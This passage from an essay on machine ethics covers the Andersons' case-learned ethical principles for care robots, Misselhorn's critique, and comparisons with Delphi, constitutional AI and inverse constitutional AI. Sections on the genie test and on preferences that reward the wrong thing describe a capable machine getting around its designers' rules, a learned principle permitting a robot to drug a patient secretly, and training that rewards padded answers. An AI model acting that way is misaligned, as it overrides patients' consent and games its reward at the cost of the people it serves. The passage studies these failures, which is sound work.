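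These explanations don't cover how the robot arrived at its scores. A patient can learn that preventing harm outweighed her autonomy, but not why the robot scored a warning as preventing harm. Anderson and Anderson had proposed in 2015 to trace each clause back to the cases behind it, so that a robot could justify an action by analogy. Liao and colleagues leave that for future work. Analogies would probably help patients more than the logical explanations do, because most people can argue with a reason like "we treated you as we would treat this other person."

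### What the Andersons built and tested

In Franz Inc.'s *EthEl*, a software vendor's page about the project, Michael Anderson called the work with the physical Nao robot "preliminary" to GenEth. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) then reported running the value-driven agent in a simulated robot and a real one. These were demonstrations, not trials with patients. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) found no evidence of ethical reasoning in commercial elder-care robots.

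Real patients would test the robot's perceptions as well as its principle. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a version of the Andersons' medication dilemma in which a resident snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. She may have forgotten, or pressed the button to be left alone. The Andersons' value-driven agent can register a refusal, but it has no perception for a patient who acknowledges the reminder but doesn't take the medicine.

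### Whose values the robot should follow

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at Göttingen, considers the Andersons' system the most detailed and promising attempt to give a care robot moral capacities, but she would have the robot learn from the patient instead of from ethicists. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019), she argues that it is unclear what makes someone an expert in ethics, and that people in a liberal democracy are entitled to their own ideas of a good life. She also thinks three duties are too few, because they do not separate physical health from mental well-being and they leave out dignity, bodily integrity and privacy. Finally, the learned rules are the same for everyone, even though one patient may dread collapsing alone and another may hate being watched.

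In Misselhorn's design, researchers would interview the people concerned about which values matter to them in care. They would organise the answers with Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, a theory of what people need to be able to do and be in order to live well. Each user would then choose between options in scenarios where the values conflict, and the robot would infer how the user ranks those values. It would keep adjusting as the user judged its decisions. Misselhorn recognises that some old people have learned to expect too little and may think they do not deserve care. She would discuss this with them in interviews and focus groups rather than let experts decide for them.

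Her complaint about the number of duties is partly out of date, because it concerns papers from 2008 and 2011. The value-driven agent has seven duties, and one of them covers her example of a patient who has stopped moving. But none of the seven covers privacy, which a patient loses when the robot notifies someone.

The complaint about individual differences is stronger. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons discuss a patient who asks his care robot for a fourth glass of wine. His doctor may have told the robot to contact her if he drinks heavily, because heavy drinking could be a sign of depression or interact dangerously with his medicines. In that case, the robot should refuse and contact her. The robot does adapt to the individual, but only by using what his doctor has said about him, without considering his own view of the risk.

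*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) offers some support to each side. Every stakeholder group put residents' autonomy before care, although safety sometimes came first. One relative said of the robot, "It should motivate but not decide." This agreement supports the Andersons' claim that people share judgements about ordinary care, but the ranking fits their 2006 principle better than the 2010 version. The residents also wanted a say in which services the robot provided, as Misselhorn would expect. One resident did not want to burden the robot too much, which may be a mild case of the low expectations she worries about. A robot trained on this resident's choices could easily mistake that reluctance for a considered preference.

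The MedEthEx cases bring out a further problem with Misselhorn's plan to rank each user's values. A patient may want her autonomy to prevail when she refuses treatment on religious grounds, but want her doctor to press her if she is refusing out of denial. No simple ranking of autonomy and health captures both wishes, but the Andersons' clauses can. Their algorithm would work just as well on a patient's verdicts as on an ethicist's, so only their choice to learn from ethicists, and not their method as Misselhorn says, prevents them from adapting to individuals. A designer could put Misselhorn's scenarios to the patient and learn clauses from the answers. If the scenarios explained when the robot would notify a doctor, the answers could also provide the advance consent that Hooker and Kim ask for.

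Misselhorn's design was still a roadmap in 2019, and she limits it to a single user who lives at home and has no cognitive impairment. If two residents of a care home both wanted the TV remote, the robot would need a way to weigh one person's values against the other's, which it could not learn from either person's profile.

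## The method's reception as a way to specify an AI's values

Misselhorn and the other critics of the care robot asked whose values it should follow, while writers on AI safety asked what would happen if someone gave a learned principle to a much more capable machine. The safety writers were concerned with value specification, the problem of stating or teaching what an AI system should aim at and respect. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) pointed out in *Machine ethics and superintelligence* that machine ethicists usually have in mind machines less capable than people, which engineers improve step by step within a human society. They thought this was a fair picture of the near future but might not hold for machines that match or surpass people.

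### The genie test

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, turned this doubt into a test. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of very capable AI. They imagine an immensely powerful genie who will return in fifty years, ask for a set of moral principles and enforce them literally throughout the universe. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one blissful experience forever. If you tell it to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. Adding rules to its goals would not help, because a machine that can outthink its designers would find ways around them.

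Muehlhauser and Helm's objection to learning principles from cases applies to the Andersons' method, but the Andersons are not their main target. When they make the objection, they name other researchers, including Guarini, Rzepka and Araki. They quote the Andersons approvingly for writing that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine". They also list the Andersons' work on Ross's duties among more than a dozen moral theories that they leave untested, and they invite readers to run the test.

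In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage criticised the whole field, arguing that it cannot guarantee good behaviour and that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good outcomes for society. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues were milder in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, finding good initial reasons to pursue the field but also risks that researchers would have to manage.

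### Actions that nobody asked about

Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons to distrust principles learned from cases. One is that a machine may learn a coincidence shared by the training and test cases. They retell a story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well on new pictures from the same batch, but it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

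The Andersons' programs could not make that mistake, because they use only features that an ethicist has named. Coincidences among those features can still mislead them. Harm and benefit never favour opposite actions in MedEthEx's four training cases or in any of the 18 cases in the dilemma, so the program's perfect score did not reveal the contradiction over chemotherapy.

The other reason is that a very capable machine will create situations unlike any of its training cases. The argument runs as follows:

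1. Ethicists give verdicts on choices between actions they already know about.
2. Many different principles fit those verdicts equally well, and they disagree only about other choices.
3. Tests on more cases of the familiar kind cannot show which of these principles the program has learned.
4. A more capable machine considers many more actions and takes the one that ranks highest, which may well be an action that no ethicist has considered.
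5. The principle still ranks that action, but no verdict supports the ranking.

MedEthEx's principle can rank each of two actions above the other. Suppose a robot could hide the drug in the food of the cancer patient who is in denial, and that doing so scores the same on harm and benefit as trying again to persuade her. Hiding the drug gets the worst possible score on autonomy, −2, while trying again gets −1. Hiding the drug therefore has differentials of (0, 0, −1) over trying again, which satisfy the principle's second clause because it allows a deficit of 1 on autonomy. Trying again has differentials of (0, 0, 1) over hiding the drug, and these satisfy the same clause. The principle thus gives the robot no reason to talk to the patient instead of drugging her in secret.

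Few ethicists would hesitate over that choice. The clause permits the deficit only because the nearest negative example had an autonomy differential of −2, so a minimum of −1 was enough to exclude it. The Andersons could repair the principle by adding the new case and training again, but someone has to think of the action first. That is easy for a robot with six possible actions, which make only fifteen pairs in any situation, but nobody can list in advance the actions of a machine that devises its own.

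### The Andersons' reply

The interviewers in the 2021 discussion with Anderson and colleagues raised a similar worry, asking whether any finite set of principles could cover every situation and whether a machine might fail to notice that a situation had an ethical side. Susan Anderson replied that, for the foreseeable future, machines would work in particular domains with a limited number of ethically relevant features. She said they would not have to recognise ethical situations, because the learned principle would govern everything they did, however trivial. Michael Anderson added that every agent with finite abilities, including people, makes mistakes and can hope to learn from them.

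He also explained why they had written so little about superintelligence. Many people regarded machine ethics as science fiction, so the Andersons kept to existing, practical problems. He left open whether superintelligent machines would ever arrive, but said that if they do, and people have given little thought to how the machines should treat humans, humans will probably have little say in the matter.

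This is a good answer for a medication robot but less convincing as a general defence, even with the Andersons' rule that machines should not decide where ethicists disagree. Ethicists would agree about hiding a drug in a patient's food, so the rule would not keep the robot out of that situation, but nobody asked them about it. The prediction about narrow domains also has not held up. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, increasingly serve as moral advisers and as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions.

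Muehlhauser and Helm's own proposal is much less developed than their objection. Like the Andersons before them, they conclude that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe, and they appeal to reflective equilibrium. But they would base those goals on what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. They leave open whose values to use, how to work out what those people would want, and whether the answers would converge. The Andersons' method at least produces a principle that a robot can use.

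### What later methods learn, and from what

In the same interview, Michael Anderson doubted that deep learning could contribute much, because it needs a lot of data and there is very little in ethics. In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington described Delphi, a neural network they had trained on 1.7 million moral judgements.

Two other methods use written principles. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles called a constitution. A language model judges answers by those principles, and developers use its judgements to train a model. Inverse constitutional AI recovers written principles from choices people have made.

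| Method | What people supply | What training produces | Can a person read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | A few cases, with features, scores and an ethicist's verdicts | Duties and numerical clauses | Yes |
| Delphi | 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers | A neural network | No |
| Constitutional AI | Written principles | A language model that tends to follow them | The principles, but not the model |
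| Inverse constitutional AI | Choices between pairs of texts | Written principles | Yes, but a model must interpret them |

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi to predict how people would judge everyday situations described in ordinary English. Delphi rates killing a bear as acceptable if it is done to save a child, but not if it is done to please a child. On unseen examples from the collection it was trained on, Delphi agreed with crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. Most of the crowdworkers were educated white Americans.

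Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth of its training data, or fewer than 2,000 judgements. A small team could collect that many, so the shortage of data was a weaker obstacle than Michael Anderson supposed, at least for predicting what people commonly think.

Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make, especially on strange questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. This is again the problem of unfamiliar actions, and nobody can search a neural network for the faulty clause. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid version, which breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgements on them, adds verdicts from ten moral rules proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, and discards judgements that conflict with the rest. The hybrid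 was 3.7% more accurate on morally charged questions that Delphi had found hard, and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. It also shows which rules and judgements led to its answer. A general rule in the hybrid can help overturn a learned judgement, whereas the Andersons' algorithm always adjusts the principle to fit the verdicts.

The 2025 paper cites Susan Anderson's essay on Asimov's laws and a 2022 article on computational ethics that the Andersons list among their projects on their website, Machine Ethics. It cites both in connection with the debate over whether to teach machines morality at all. Delphi's designers trace their method to a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, so its similarity to the Andersons' method is not evidence that they influenced it.

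Agreement with people is a limited test. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that most tests check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios, which may not show how well it would reason in actual use. The same criticism applies to the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test.

### Written constitutions, forwards and backwards

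Constitutional AI departs furthest from the Andersons' view that a machine's program can contain no vagueness. Its principles can be as loose as "do what's best for humanity", because a language model can interpret ordinary words to some extent. This makes a constitution far easier to write than a set of clauses, but the principles are still vague, and the model has to interpret them in each case.

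The closest parallel to the Andersons' method is the work of Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They start with pairs of texts and a record of which one somebody preferred, much as the Andersons start with pairs of actions and an ethicist's verdict. The aim is to find the constitution c that will

maximise agreement(p₀, p(c)), with at most n principles in c

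where p₀ stands for the original choices and p(c) for the choices a language model makes when it follows c.

A language model first proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. It then checks how often each principle predicts the recorded choices and keeps those that predict best. ILP requires a principle to fit every case, but this method accepts one that is right more often than wrong. It therefore handles people's inconsistent choices better, but unlike GenEth, it does not prompt them to explain how two cases differ.

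Findeis and colleagues tested whether the method could recover values that a model does not already favour by reversing every choice in a set of human preferences. They derived constitutions from 65 of the reversed choices and tested them on another 65. With a constitution, the language model GPT-4o matched 66% of the test choices, compared with 27% for a standard AI judge without one. When they repeated the experiment with 324 choices for deriving constitutions and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%.

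The low baseline is partly a product of the design, because a judge that shares most people's preferences will disagree with their opposites. Reversing the judge's baseline answers would have scored 73%, better than the constitution did. Still, the experiment shows that a short list of principles can steer a model against its usual preferences. An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than chance with the same constitutions. The effect of the principles therefore depends on the model that interprets them, whereas the Andersons' clauses, though harder for a person to read, give the same result on any computer once the scores are fixed.

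Findeis and colleagues also derived separate constitutions for two people, from 9 and 12 choices. Each constitution improved the model's predictions for its own user but did not transfer well to the other, though with so few choices they had none left over for testing. Separate constitutions are close to the personalisation Misselhorn wanted for care robots. Findeis and colleagues build on constitutional AI and earlier work on rule learning, so their method, too, resembles the Andersons' but was not influenced by it.

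### When preferences reward the wrong thing

Findeis and colleagues say that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, so a good fit does not show that a principle is the one people had in mind. They also used their method to look for preferences that developers might not want to teach. A rule to choose the overly long answer matched 57.1% of the choices it applied to in one large collection and 57.7% in another. A rule to choose numbered lists applied less often, but matched 73% of those choices in one collection and 72% in another.

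The people who made these choices may not have been thinking about length or lists, but training a model on those choices may reward both and produce a model that pads its answers.

A robot that chooses among six actions could not have revealed this problem. If the ethicist scores an action wrongly, the robot may choose the wrong one, but it cannot invent a seventh that scores well without helping the patient. A language model can vary its answers in countless ways, and training pushes it towards whatever earns a reward. The Andersons' demonstrations show that a principle can rank actions chosen by the robot's designers, but they do not show how the principle would fare if a machine searched for new actions that satisfied it.

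### Learning rules from cases since 2025

Some recent work cites the Andersons' method directly. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) cites MedEthEx and EthEl among earlier attempts to resolve conflicts between ethical principles. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) includes the Ethical Turing Test in its review of ways to evaluate ethical machines. Both papers treat the Andersons' work as background, and neither citation is evidence that anyone has adopted the method.

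ILP has continued to develop, most impressively in FOLD, a family of algorithms that learn general rules with exceptions. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), these algorithms learn from small datasets, are about as accurate as deep learning, and can explain every decision. This claim is about ILP in general, not moral cases. But a rule with exceptions is closer to Ross's prima facie duties than a list of minimum differentials is, so FOLD would be a natural choice for anyone repeating the Andersons' work today.

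Law is another promising field for learning principles from cases. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) seeks general principles in groups of similar court precedents, and *XAI-LAW* (2026) presents a logic-programming tool for modelling, explaining and learning legal decisions. Courts have published reasoned verdicts on a vast number of real disputes, and unlike ethicists they have the authority to settle them. Lawyers are also practised at finding the relevant difference between similar cases, which ethicists must do when they use GenEth. Lawyers argue in public over whether that difference justifies a different verdict, a check that GenEth lacks.
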